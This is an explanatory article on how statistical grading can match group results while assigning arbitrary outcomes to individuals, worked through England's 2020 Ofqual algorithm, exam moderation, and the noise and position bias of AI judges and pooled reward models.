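# When an automated judgment is right on average but arbitrary for individuals

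## What does it mean to be right on average and arbitrary for one person?

An automated judgment is a score, grade or verdict that a computer produces by a fixed procedure, usually one based on statistics from earlier cases. Banks use such judgments to decide on loans, some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and AI companies use them to grade the answers that language models write. The people responsible normally check the procedure on a large group, for example by looking at whether the expected share of loans went bad or a plausible share of students passed. A procedure can do well on that check and still give many people results that nothing about them justifies.

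In August 2020, after the government had cancelled exams in England because of the pandemic, Ofqual, the regulator of exams and qualifications, issued grades from a statistical model that kept national results fairly close to those of earlier years. It abandoned these grades within days. Before the results came out, Huy Duong had warned in written evidence to Parliament, *COVID-19's effects 2020 A-level grades for Matthews Arnold School in Oxford*, that the scheme might be "collectively fair" but unfair to individuals. He said the national spread of grades would look normal because some students would get higher grades than they deserved and others lower.

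### The terms

A score is calibrated if the outcome occurs at the rate the score gives among all the cases that receive it. When a model gives 200 students a 30% chance of an A and 60 of them get one, the model is calibrated at 30%. This doesn't show that 30% was an accurate score for any one of the 200. Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, notes that practitioners regard calibration over a whole population as a weak guarantee of accuracy. For example, if 30% of all students get an A, a model that gives every student a score of 30% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling a brilliant student from a hopeless one.

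Individual accuracy is how often, or how closely, a judgment matches the truth in individual cases. A second model might give 60 of the same 200 students a 100% chance of an A and the other 140 no chance, and be right every time. Both models are calibrated, but only the second is accurate about individuals.

Distribution matching forces the overall spread of results to equal a target, such as last year's share of each grade. The target can also come from another test of the same people, as it does in New South Wales. *Assessment moderation*, a guide from NESA, the state's education standards authority, gives the example of six students whose school marks average 66 and whose state exam marks average 68. NESA adjusts the school marks so that their average, highest and lowest values equal those of the exam marks. Both sets of marks then total 409, but one student with 80 in the exam ends up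 with a school mark of 74, and another with 72 in the exam ends up with 77. These differences need not be a fault, because schoolwork and exams test different things, but they show that matching totals leave a lot of room for individual marks to differ.

A result is arbitrary when it depends on something other than the quality of the person or answer that the judgment should measure. In 2020 Co-op Academy Leeds entered some weak students for biology at GCSE, the exams that students in England take at 16, hoping they would get a 1 or a 2, the lowest grades. *From 1 to 8*, in Schools Week, reports that the model gave them grades that fitted the school's earlier biology entrants, who had been high achievers. Those students gained, but the same general complaint applied to students who lost. *A-Levels 2020* (2020), from the higher-education think tank HEPI, objected that the method judged students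 on "the merits of previous cohorts from the same school".

Being arbitrary is a different fault from being wrong. If a student deserved a B and got one because the school usually gets Bs, the grade is correct but the grounds for it are arbitrary. A grade can also be wrong but hardly arbitrary, as when strong evidence supports a pass for a student who would have failed.

### Ten identical students

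Suppose ten students have the same marks and the same reports from their teachers, and, judging from similar students, each has a 10% chance of failing. That 10% may be perfectly calibrated as a score, but a certificate shows only a pass or a fail, so somebody has to choose one for each student.

If all ten pass, each pass has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of wrong results is 10 × 0.1 = 1. No rule that uses only this information does better. But the failure rate is now zero, when experience points to one in ten. An official who cares about the rate can repair it by failing one student. That student had a 90% chance of deserving a pass, which contributes 0.9 expected errors, and the nine who pass contribute 0.1 each:

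0.9 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.8

The class now has the expected failure rate and nearly twice as many expected errors. The ten students are identical, so the choice of who fails has to depend on something like alphabetical order, a coin flip, or the order of names in a spreadsheet. There is a one-in-ten chance that the chosen student really would have failed, but the choice is arbitrary even then.

Psychologists see this arithmetic in experiments on probability matching. Suppose one button pays out on 70% of trials and another on 30%. A player who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while a player who presses the two in a 70–30 split wins only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²; see *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*). The students' case works the same way. A lottery that gave each student a one-in-ten chance of failing would also produce 1.8 expected errors, and over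 many classes it would satisfy any regulator who looked only at the failure rate.

The target is also less certain than it seems. If ten students each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that exactly one would fail is only 39%. There is a 35% chance that none would and a 26% chance that two or more would.

Better information reduces the problem. Switching the judgment on one student from pass to fail changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is that student's chance of failing. The switch adds errors when *p* is below one half and removes them when *p* is above it. Suppose a mock exam shows that two students each have a 40% chance of failing and the other eight each have a 2.5% chance. Or suppose a more thorough test puts one student at 91% and the other nine at 1% each. The expected number of failures is still one in both cases.

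| Chances of failing | Expected wrong results if all pass | Expected wrong results if the likeliest student (or one of them) fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ten students at 10% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Two at 40%, eight at 2.5% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One at 91%, nine at 1% | 1.0 | 0.18 |

After the mock exam, the official still has to toss a coin, but only between two people. The more thorough test removes the conflict, because the failure that meets the target is also the best guess about the individual.

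### Where the individual errors come from

When all ten students pass, one error is still expected because there is too little evidence about each student. More evidence reduces that expected error, but only up to a point. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* mentions exam anxiety, last-minute revision and the combination of questions on the paper as causes of unpredictable variation in normal years, and a student's record will reveal little about any of them in advance.

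A judge is noisy when its verdicts vary even though the thing being judged has stayed the same. If a rule passes all ten students, one of whom should fail, it makes one error. If a careless process then flips one verdict in twenty at random, the expected number of errors rises to 1.4. People are noisy judges of text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two AI answers and later judged the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where their first preference had been slight.

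The verdicts of AI judges, which are language models that score or compare answers, also vary. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers in both orders. Depending on the judge, the verdict changed with the order on 11% to 22% of pairs. One judge, a small Google model, gave identical results whenever Han and Kim repeated the whole procedure, yet its verdict still depended on the order for 14% of pairs. Asking it the same question again would not have revealed this fault.

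The group target accounts for the extra 0.8 errors in the ten-student example. More evidence and more consistent judges cannot always remove this kind of error. If three students in a class deserve the top grade and the target leaves room for two, one of them will miss it however well their teachers know them. Small groups are most at risk because their results vary more from year to year. At the school Duong studied, 33%, 10% and 16% of physics students got an A*, the top grade at A-level (the exams students take at 18), in three successive years, in classes of 9, 10 and 19. Duong compares this to tossing a coin, where 200 tosses will probably give close to 100 heads, but nobody should insist that four tosses give exactly two.

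### Exams, AI judges and reward models

Exam moderation exists because teachers mark some of the work that counts towards a qualification, and some teachers are more generous than others. Most of the school systems in Ofqual's *International approaches to moderation of non-examination assessments in secondary education* (2018) use some form of it. In England an exam board re-marks a sample. According to Cambridge OCR's *Moderation and regression* (2026), the board asks for the work of 15 students when a school enters between 16 and 100, and keeps the teachers' marks if they fall within a set tolerance of the moderator's. Otherwise it fits a line through the two sets of marks and adjusts by the overall trend, "not by looking at candidates individually". According to Ofqual's 2026 guide for schools, the adjustment applies to every student in the school, including those outside the sample. A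 student whose work the teacher marked correctly can therefore lose marks because the teacher was generous to others. There are exceptions for extreme outliers, and for small entries, where the moderator sees everyone's work.

AI judges work from a prompt that contains criteria or a rubric. They are cheaper and faster than human graders (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026), and developers often combine their verdicts to rank whole systems. A judge has system-level agreement when it ranks systems as humans do, and item-level agreement when it gives each answer the verdict humans would. It can have much more of one than the other. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 put 34 of 36 pairs of systems in the same order as human voters, but its agreement with them on single comparisons was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that gap comes from noise in the human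 votes, since only one person voted on each comparison. On a different task, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 27 of 54 AI judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, at roughly 0.80. Groups of humans can also agree on rankings while disagreeing on single items. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), crowdworkers and screened experts disagreed substantially on single items but ranked six models identically, although the same disagreement would probably change a ranking of ten.

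*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard way to train a language model with a reward model, which is to collect comparisons from many people, fit one reward model to the pooled comparisons, and train the language model to produce outputs that it scores higher. This overlooks raters and users with minority tastes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that such a reward model cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That seems too strong when comparing two answers, since unanimity should produce a large gap in score and an even split almost none. But a tiny gap is ambiguous, because it can mean either that users don't care which answer they get or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

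### Why hold a group to a target at all?

The case for group targets starts from the fact that unadjusted marks are arbitrary too, because a student's result depends on who happened to teach them. *Statistical moderation*, written for schools by VCAA, the exam authority in Victoria, Australia, compares two schools and explains that students get higher marks for the same standard of work where the tasks are easier and the marking is generous. Ofqual gave the same reason for standardising teachers' grades in its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), which describes fairness between students at different schools as the key purpose and compares the exercise to coursework moderation.

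Comparing grades between years is a different problem, because nobody knows exactly how hard an exam is until students have sat it. If a paper turns out two marks harder than the last one, exam boards should lower the grade boundaries by two marks, but examiners are not very good at detecting such differences by reading scripts. In *Maintaining Standards*, a report for Ofqual, Paul Newton explains that English boards have for about a century relied on the cohort instead. A large national cohort is much less likely to change from one year to the next than the difficulty of a paper, so a sudden jump in the pass rate is more likely to come from the paper. Newton quotes a 1928 formulation, "The candidates are not like a fruit crop", which a blight can ruin in any one year. Boards now also allow for the cohort's earlier exam results.

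Employers and universities rely on consistent grading standards when they compare applicants from different schools and years, and Parliament made consistency part of Ofqual's duties. The *Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009* requires regulated qualifications to give a reliable indication of knowledge, skills and understanding, which concerns the individual student. It also requires them to indicate a consistent level of attainment over time, which concerns groups of students. The Act lists both requirements under one objective and does not rank them.

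How strictly the target limits grades matters a great deal. Official guidance, *GCSE and A level grading*, states that there are no quotas and no cap on how many students can get each grade. Newton, however, reports that in the first years after a qualification is reformed, boards carry standards forward using statistics alone, which does cap national pass rates. In other years, by Newton's account, examiners may depart from the statistics only with a persuasive justification, and boards have come to defer to the numbers because they trust examiners' judgment less than they used to.

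Even so, in an ordinary year the statistics only move the grade boundary. Two students with the same mark on the same paper get the same grade, and each student's own answers determine whether they reach the boundary. Duong saw that the 2020 arrangements would remove this protection. They would in effect set separate boundaries for every subject in every school, relying heavily on the results of students who had already left.

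## How did England's 2020 model turn a school's past results into a student's grade?

For each subject at each school, Ofqual's Direct Centre Performance model ("centre" is the official word for a school or college) predicted how many students should get each grade, mainly from the school's recent results. It then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, sets out the method, and its *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020) obliged the exam boards to follow it.

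### What schools submitted

Schools sent the exam boards a teacher grade and a place in a rank order for every student in every subject. The teacher grade was the one the student would most likely have achieved. Teachers ranked the students within each grade, and the boards combined these lists into one for the school. Two members of staff signed off each set of judgments, the head of the school declared them correct, and nobody was allowed to tell the students or their parents. By early June the boards had more than 5 million teacher grades.

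Ofqual wanted the rankings because it trusted teachers' comparisons more than their grades. In the research it reviewed, about half of teachers' past predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low, but the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.76 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. A teacher who predicts one grade too high for every student may still rank them correctly. With a ranking, the boards could lower the grades without changing the order.

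The order was uncertain too, particularly in the middle of the list, as the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020) pointed out a week before the A-level results. Teachers had to put one student 17th and another 18th even if they couldn't tell which was better. Ofqual allowed for this only in schools with more than 500 students in GCSE English language or mathematics. Those schools could rank students with lower grades in groups of ten, and everyone in a group received the highest grade the model gave to any of them.

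Everywhere else, the model treated each school's ranking of its students as correct. Ofqual considered adjusting the rankings for bias against particular groups of students but decided not to, because it could not tell which schools' rankings were biased or by how much. It also let GCSE students entered for an easier paper receive a 6 or higher, although the highest possible grade on that paper is a 5. Capping them at 5 would have meant either changing the school's ranking or limiting the grades of students ranked below them who were entered for the harder paper.

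### Why Ofqual did not issue the teacher grades

Teacher grades would have raised the share of A-level entries getting an A* from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share getting a B or above from 51% to 65%. For comparison, the share getting an A or above changed by about one percentage point between 2018 and 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day, although they knew that every year some students have a bad day.

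Some of the surplus can be explained without assuming that teachers were generous. Under the teachers' grades, 0.3% of entries would have failed, compared with 2.5% in 2019. As with the ten identical students, if teachers predict a pass for everyone who will probably pass, they miss the few who will fail. But this can't explain the extra A*s, because a teacher who always predicts the most likely grade will tend to predict too few of a rare top grade. The near doubling of A*s therefore looks like real optimism.

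Schools also differed in how optimistic they were, and Ofqual had no time to train teachers to a common standard. The education secretary had directed it to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years as far as possible. In its interim report, Ofqual said that giving students too low a grade would do more damage than giving them too high a one, but it weighed this against the credibility of the grades and fairness to students in other years. It decided to hold national results roughly steady while being lenient in smaller ways.

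### The approaches Ofqual rejected

Ofqual rejected the simplest way to hit a national target, which was to lower every school's teacher grades by the same amount. That would have left students at schools that graded cautiously at a disadvantage to students at schools that had inflated their grades the most. Ofqual also rejected a single national formula linking earlier results to grades, because schools with similar intakes get different results.

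The boards could instead have predicted each student's grade from that student's own earlier exams. Ofqual put the correlation between earlier results and A-level results at 0.57 to 0.71. It judged this strong enough to predict results for groups but too weak for individuals, especially because the predictions would have overridden the teachers' rankings. It also said the method "might be considered akin to profiling".

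That left methods that predict a spread of grades for each school and then assign those grades to students in rank order. Ofqual tested eleven versions on the 2019 results. Most used regression, a technique for fitting a formula to past data, while three carried each school's past grades forward more directly. Ofqual chose one of these three. They were consistently among the most accurate and were easier for four exam boards to run identically across as many as 157 qualifications. One of the regression models could not be used for GCSEs because the calculation failed to settle on an answer.

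Ofqual rejected individual prediction because it considered a student's own GCSEs too weak a guide to their A-level grade. It isn't obvious why the results of other students who took the subject at the same school three years earlier should be a better guide. Ofqual's answer was that the school's record set only the overall spread of grades, and teachers decided where each student ranked within it. But whether the third-ranked student gets an A depends on how many As there are. The Royal Statistical Society complained that Ofqual had released very little about why it had based the model on schools' past performance. The Society thought that collecting each student's mock results, coursework marks and earlier exam results might have allowed individual adjustments.

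### Predicting the school's grades

The core of the model is one line, which the boards applied separately at each grade:

P = c + r(q − p)

Apart from *r*, every symbol is a percentage of students reaching that grade or a higher one.

- *c* is the school's past result in the subject. For A-levels the boards pooled three years, and for most GCSEs one or two.
- *p* is the result those past students would have had if they had done as well as students across the country with similar earlier exam results.
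- *q* is the same national expectation for the school's 2020 students.
- *r* is the match rate, the proportion of students whose earlier results the boards could find. They worked it out for the past students and for the current ones and used the lower figure.
- *P* is the prediction for the school in 2020.

To find *p* and *q* at A-level, the boards sorted students nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE grade and calculated what percentage of each band got each grade in the subject. In Ofqual's example, 36.1% of the top band got an A* and 78.6% got at least an A. In the fifth band, the figures were 0.5% and 6.7%. The boards then averaged these percentages over the school's students.

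If every student has a match, *r* is 1 and the formula becomes P = q + (c − p). This is the national expectation for the current students, adjusted by how far the school's past results were above or below the national expectation for its past students. If there are no matches, *r* is 0 and the school gets its old results again.

The model was based on the assumption that a school would keep beating or missing national expectations by the same margin. Ofqual considered projecting schools' trends forward but found few trends. Only 0.8% of schools had GCSE results that rose by more than the national change in both 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason not to extrapolate in general, but not doing so tied students at a school that really had improved to the school's average over its last three years.

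### Ofqual's example of 35 students

The interim report follows an imaginary school with 35 students in an A-level subject. In the previous three years 89 students had taken the subject there. Six got an A*, 11 an A, 21 a B, 28 a C, 13 a D and 6 an E, and 4 got a U, meaning that they failed. The boards could match 85 of the 89 past students and 31 of the 35 current ones, so *r* is the smaller of 85/89 and 31/35, which is 0.886. (A later table in Ofqual's report has 91 past students, which makes almost no difference.)

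At grade B, for example, 38 of the 89 past students got a B or better, so *c* is 42.7%. National patterns would have given them 38.3% and would give the current students, whose GCSEs are a little stronger, 43.7%. The prediction is therefore

42.7 + 0.886 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%

and 47.5% of 35 students is 16.6, which rounds to 17. The other grades work the same way:

| Grade or above | *c* | *p* | *q* | *P* | *P* × 35 students | Ranks given this grade |
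|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 2.8 | 1–3 |
| A | 19.1% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 7.8 | 4–8 |
| B | 42.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 47.5% | 16.6 | 9–17 |
| C | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.0% | 27.7 | 18–28 |
| D | 88.8% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 92.2% | 32.3 | 29–32 |
| E | 95.5% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 33.9 | 33–34 |
| U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35 | 35 |

Three students get an A*, and the student ranked 35th gets a provisional U because four students failed in earlier years. If the current students' GCSE results had been no better than their predecessors', the 34th student would have received a provisional U too.

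The last student's work affected their grade only by placing them last in the class. Their teachers might have given them a D, but the model did not use teacher grades for a class of this size. If all 35 students had worked harder than any class before them, it would not have raised the last student's grade, because the order would have been the same. At a school where nobody had failed for years, the same work could have earned a pass.

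### Where a student's own exam record went

Each student's GCSEs entered the calculation only as part of the school's average, through *q*. If one of the 35 students had been in the top GCSE band instead of the fifth, *q* at grade A would have been higher by (78.6 − 6.7)/31, or 2.3 points, and *P* would have been 24.4% instead of 22.4%. The number of students due an A or above would then have been 8.6 instead of 7.8, which rounds to nine instead of eight.

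The extra A goes to whoever is ninth on the list. The student with the better GCSEs still gets a C if they are 20th, or a U if they are 35th. In both cases, the classmate in ninth place moves from a B to an A because of exams that student took two years earlier.

Ofqual deliberately did not use a student's own past results to set that student's grade, so that poor GCSEs would not hold back someone who had since improved. This also meant that excellent GCSEs could not protect a student from their school's weak record. Ofqual later published work on identifying outlying students for whom the process "could not be relied upon".

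### Imputed marks and national cut-scores

The grades in the table were provisional because thousands of school predictions, each rounded to whole students, might not add up to the national result Ofqual wanted. To correct the total, the boards needed to know which students were closest to a grade boundary. Exam marks would normally show this, but in 2020 the boards had to create marks from each student's rank and the school's predicted grades.

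They gave each grade a stretch of 100 marks, with U running from 0 to 100, E from 100 to 200, and so on up to A*, which started at 600. A student's imputed mark was

100 × [k + (P<sub>k</sub> − s) / (P<sub>k</sub> − P<sub>k+1</sub>)]

Here *k* is the provisional grade as a number, from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*. *P<sub>k</sub>* is the school's predicted percentage of students at that grade or above, and *P<sub>k+1</sub>* is the same percentage for the next grade up, or zero if there is none. The symbol *s* is the student's position in the class as a percentage, which is the rank minus a half, divided by the number of students.

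For the 17th of the 35 students, the last to get a B, *s* is 16.5/35, or 47.14%. The prediction was 47.48% for a B or above and 22.38% for an A or above, so the fraction is 0.34/25.10, or about 0.01. With *k* equal to 4, the mark is 401. The 18th student gets 392 and the 35th gets 46. Nobody marked any work to produce these numbers. The 17th student is one mark above the boundary because 16.6 was rounded up to 17.

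The boards then pooled the imputed marks from all schools in a subject, using only students with matched earlier results. They set the national cut-score for each grade so that the share of these students reaching it was as close as possible to the predicted national share. If the cut-score for a B had risen from 400 to 405, the 17th student would have dropped to a C without anything changing at the school. If the cut-score for an E had fallen to 46, the 35th student would have passed. *A level results 2020* (2020), by the school-data research group FFT Education Datalab, notes that Ofqual did not seem to have published how often this step changed a grade.

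The model also made it hard for a very strong student to get a top grade at a school with no history of them. If a school had no A* in three years and its intake had not changed, *P* at A* was zero. The best student's imputed mark could then be at most just below 600, and that student would get an A* only if the national cut-score fell far enough.

### Small classes

Past percentages mean little when they come from a handful of students, so Ofqual used teacher grades for small groups. It measured the size of a group by the harmonic mean of the number of current students and the number of past ones:

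H = 1 / (0.5/n<sub>current</sub> + 0.5/n<sub>past</sub>)

The harmonic mean of two numbers is never more than twice the smaller one, so a long history can't give a tiny class a large *H*. A short history also keeps *H* low for a large class. For example, a class of 30 at a school with only three past students has an *H* of 5.5.

Students received their teacher grades if *H* was below 5 or the school had never entered anyone for the subject. If *H* was above 15, the model alone set the school's spread of grades. Between those values, in what it called the taper, Ofqual combined the two, giving teacher grades a weight of (15 − *H*)/10, so they counted for less in larger groups.

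A school with 8 current students and 24 past ones has an *H* of 1/(0.0625 + 0.0208), or 12. Teacher grades therefore get a weight of (15 − 12)/10, or 0.3, and the model gets 0.7. If teachers gave four of the eight students an A or above (50%) and the model predicted two (25%), the school's new figure is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 25 = 32.5%. That is 2.6 students, so three get an A or above. Teacher grades always had some weight in a class of seven or fewer, because its *H* was always below 14. The 35-student school has an *H* of about 50, so its teacher grades got no weight.

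Ofqual had considered a smoother formula in which the weight on teacher grades falls as groups grow but never reaches zero. At the 35-student school, that weight would have been about 11%. Ofqual rejected the formula because it wanted to grade larger groups by statistics alone, and cutting the weight to zero at a chosen size would have treated schools on either side of that size very differently.

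The thresholds of 5 and 15 were a compromise. Ofqual simulated different thresholds on 2019 data, assuming that teachers graded 30% of students one grade too high. These raised the national share of A-levels at A or above by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for thresholds of 1 and 10 and 1.5 for thresholds of 10 and 20. Ofqual could have cancelled the rise by marking down students in large classes, but decided that they should not get lower grades because grading in small classes was generous.

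### Who escaped, and what happened to results

Whether the model touched a student's grade therefore depended a great deal on the subject. This table shows the share of schools in each category for four A-levels, and how far the proportion of students getting an A or above exceeded the national prediction:

| Subject | Teacher grades only | Mixture | Model only | A or above, compared with prediction |
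|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9% | 20% | 71% | +0.4 points |
| Further mathematics | 38% | 44% | 18% | +6.3 points |
| French | 51% | 40% | 9% | +10.1 points |
| Latin | 72% | 25% | 3% | +19.7 points |

These are shares of schools, and schools with small classes have few students in those classes. Based on 2019 entries, more than half of the country's A-level classes would have been at or below the threshold of 15, but those classes held only about a fifth of the students.

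The effect is easiest to see in students who took both mathematics and further mathematics, a harder course that usually has smaller classes. In 2019, 73% of them got a higher grade in mathematics than in further mathematics, and 0.2% got a lower one. In 2020, those shares were 57% and 3.1%. The students' relative ability in the two subjects probably hadn't changed that much in a year, but more of their further mathematics grades came from teachers.

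Over all A-level subjects, the calculated grades ended up much closer to the 2019 results than to the teacher grades:

| | A* | A or above | B or above | C or above | E or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 results | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% | 75.5% | 97.5% |
| Teacher grades, 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% | 87.0% | 99.7% |
| Calculated grades, 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 78.0% | 98.2% |

The process lowered 39% of teacher grades, or about 281,000 of the 718,276 entries, and raised 2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of entries fell by two or more. The remaining 59% kept the teacher's grade, as the rules required for small classes.

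Even the combinations of grades looked normal. Among students taking three A-levels, 1.7% got three A*s, compared with 1.6% in 2019, and 3.5% got three As, compared with 3.6%. This reassured Ofqual about university admissions, which depend on roughly the usual number of applicants meeting their offers. The figures are good evidence that about the usual number would do so but, as Duong had warned, they are not evidence that the right students got the grades.

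### Scotland's method

Scotland also cancelled its exams, and teachers there were optimistic too. According to Tes, an education magazine, their estimates would have raised the pass rate at Higher, the main qualification for university entrance, to 88.8%, 14 percentage points above 2019. The Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA) had asked schools to estimate results in 19 bands, which were finer than grades.

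SQA began with those estimates and checked whether each school's results fell within a range based on its past four years. It widened this range by a further allowance in each direction, and schools with no history in a course kept their estimates, according to notes to a review published by the Scottish Government. SQA's *2020 National Qualifications and Awards Results Report* (2020) says the adjustment could in principle raise or lower grades. SQA did not have earlier exam results for students at National 5, the rough equivalent of GCSE, or for some at Higher. SQA's *National Qualifications 2020 Awarding* (2020) gives this and the small numbers taking some courses as reasons for not using a purely statistical approach. It also says that senior staff and subject assessors would meet to sign off the final spread of grades.

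A Scottish school could therefore keep its estimates if they looked plausible, whereas in England the model replaced the teachers' spread of grades in every large group, whether or not it looked plausible. But when a Scottish school's estimates fell outside its range, its students were in much the same position as English students. Guy Nason, a statistician at Imperial College London, pointed out in Tes' *SQA results day 2020* (2020) that a student's grade could change because of what other students and teachers at the same school had done.

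## How often was the 2020 grade right for the student, and do ordinary exams do better?

There were no exam results in summer 2020 to check the grades against, so Ofqual tested its models on the 2019 exams. It used results up to 2018 to predict each student's grade, and counted how often the prediction matched the grade the student had received.

### The test on 2019 results

In the summary of *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, Ofqual reported that its predictions for 51 of 55 A-levels were within one grade for more than 90% of students. That count leaves out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject, on the grounds that the live process would treat small groups differently. With every school included, the count falls to 41.

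Being within one grade is an easy standard to meet. Giving every student a B would have met it for about 68% of A-level entries in 2019, because that share received an A, a B or a C. One grade can also matter a great deal. Dennis Sherwood (2019), in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That’s the good news…*, lists university places, apprenticeships and compulsory resits among the things it can affect. Sherwood is an independent consultant who has campaigned for years about the reliability of grades.

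Ofqual's main measure for comparing models was stricter. It counted only exact matches, and an annex to the interim report gives the rates for the chosen model in every subject. These are some of them, with all schools included:

| A-level | Entries | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
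| Physics | 36,025 | 58.5% | 95.5% |
| Further mathematics | 13,473 | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| Music | 5,056 | 47.0% | 91.9% |
| German | 2,857 | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |

History had the highest rate of all 55 subjects and Italian the lowest. In 22 subjects the model was right for fewer than half the students. Weighting each subject by its entries gives an overall rate of 61%, which means about 287,000 wrong grades out of 733,000. The same calculation for the 22 GCSEs that Ofqual tested gives 63%, with subject rates ranging from 74.5% in English language to 33.7% in dance. Ofqual thought the GCSE rates were perhaps 1.5 percentage points too low, because recent reforms had left it with fewer years of data for the test than it would have in 2020.

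A model can be wrong often but rarely by much. Suppose it predicts that two too few students in a class of 30 will reach each of the six grade boundaries. At each boundary, two students then get one grade lower than they should have, so 12 students, or 40% of the class, get the wrong grade.

Ofqual turned down a slightly more accurate model, which put less weight on a school's history when few students had taken the subject there before. It was more accurate than the chosen model in all eight subjects where Ofqual compared every approach, though only by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. But its errors were more closely related to the make-up of a school's students, such as the share who were girls. Ofqual gave up a little accuracy for individuals in return for more even treatment of groups.

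### The test used rankings that no teacher could have given

In 2020 the model relied on teachers' rankings of their students. Ofqual had no such rankings for 2019, so it ranked those students by their marks in the same exams whose results it was trying to predict. It said "the only limitation" of this substitute was ties between students with equal marks. But later in the chapter it said that the model's accuracy was comparable to a normal year's if teachers' rankings were correct.

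That is a large assumption. With the students already in the right order, the test could go wrong only by predicting the wrong number of each grade for a school. It left out every error that would come from putting students in the wrong order. The 61% is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate of what happened in 2020. (The special treatment of small classes works in the other direction, if teachers' grades for those classes were more accurate than the model's would have been.)

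Suppose four students in a class of ten deserve an A and six deserve a B, and the model gets those numbers exactly right. If the teacher ranks the first and second students in the wrong order, both still get an A. But if the teacher swaps the fourth and fifth, who might be two marks apart in an exam, both get the wrong grade. The class still has four As and six Bs, so no check on the school's results would find the error.

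Now suppose the teacher knows the best two students and the weakest two, but can't tell the six in between apart and ranks them arbitrarily. Two of the six deserve an A, and the two ranked highest will get one. On average, 0.67 students will both deserve an A and get it (2 × 2/6), so 1.33 will miss an A they deserved and 1.33 will get one they didn't deserve. That makes about 2.7 wrong grades in a class of ten, even though the model's prediction for the class was perfect.

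This is most likely in the middle of a class, because students of average ability tend to be close together. The Royal Statistical Society, which had warned about middle ranks before the results came out, said statisticians have techniques to account for such uncertainty. Even a simple check by Ofqual would have helped, such as shuffling neighbouring students in the 2019 data to see how quickly the accuracy fell.

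The correlation of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' predictions and actual grades, from the research Ofqual reviewed, allows a rough guess. Suppose a teacher's ranking has a correlation of *r* with exam marks, both follow a bell curve, and half the students deserve a B or better. The share of students whom the ranking puts on the wrong side of that boundary is then

arccos(*r*) / π

This comes to 23% when *r* is 0.76 and 18% when it is 0.85. So even if a school had been given exactly the right number of Bs, around one student in five could have ended up on the wrong side of this one boundary. Part of the disagreement would come from the exam, though, because a student who has a bad day in June drops below classmates whom the teacher had rightly placed lower.

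### How reliable is an ordinary exam grade?

For this reason the Royal Statistical Society, though critical of the 2020 method, said that people should not hold it to a higher standard than exams. Exam results also depend on which questions come up, who marks the answers and how the student feels that day. Ofqual similarly defended the model by saying that its predictions were broadly as accurate as marking is consistent in a normal year.

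It measured marking by the chance that a student receives the "definitive" grade, which is the grade the student would have received if the senior examiner had marked the work. Senior examiners set the standard that other examiners are supposed to follow, and the boards can compare their marks with other examiners' marks on the same answers. The chance is lower in subjects with long written answers, because competent examiners are more likely to disagree about an essay than about a sum. For GCSE English it is only about 61%, according to an FE Week article on resits.

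Across all subjects, about three in four grades are right on average, which is the origin of the often-repeated claim that one in four is wrong. Sherwood, in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, calculates that about 200,000 of the 811,776 A-level grades awarded in one summer in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were wrong, along with more than 1.3 million of 5.5 million GCSE grades.

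It is debatable whether these grades were "wrong". If two examiners can both defend their marks for the same essay, the senior examiner's isn't obviously the right one. But the student's grade was still arbitrary, because it depended on who marked the paper.

Ofqual's comparison looks weaker beside these averages. Ofqual compared the ranges of rates across subjects, which do overlap. But about 25% of A-level grades differ from the senior examiner's, while 39% of the model's predictions differed from the real grade, even with a perfect ranking.

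In GCSE English language, the model matched 74.5% of actual grades, while exams give only about 61% of students the definitive grade. These figures measure agreement with different things, so they don't show that the model, which never saw a student's work, was more reliable than an examiner who had read it. The test counted a prediction as right if it matched the exam grade, even if that grade was wrong because of a marking error. If a harsh examiner gave a 3 to a student who deserved a 4, the low mark also pushed the student down the ranking that Ofqual fed into the model. That made the model more likely to predict a 3, which the test would have counted as right.

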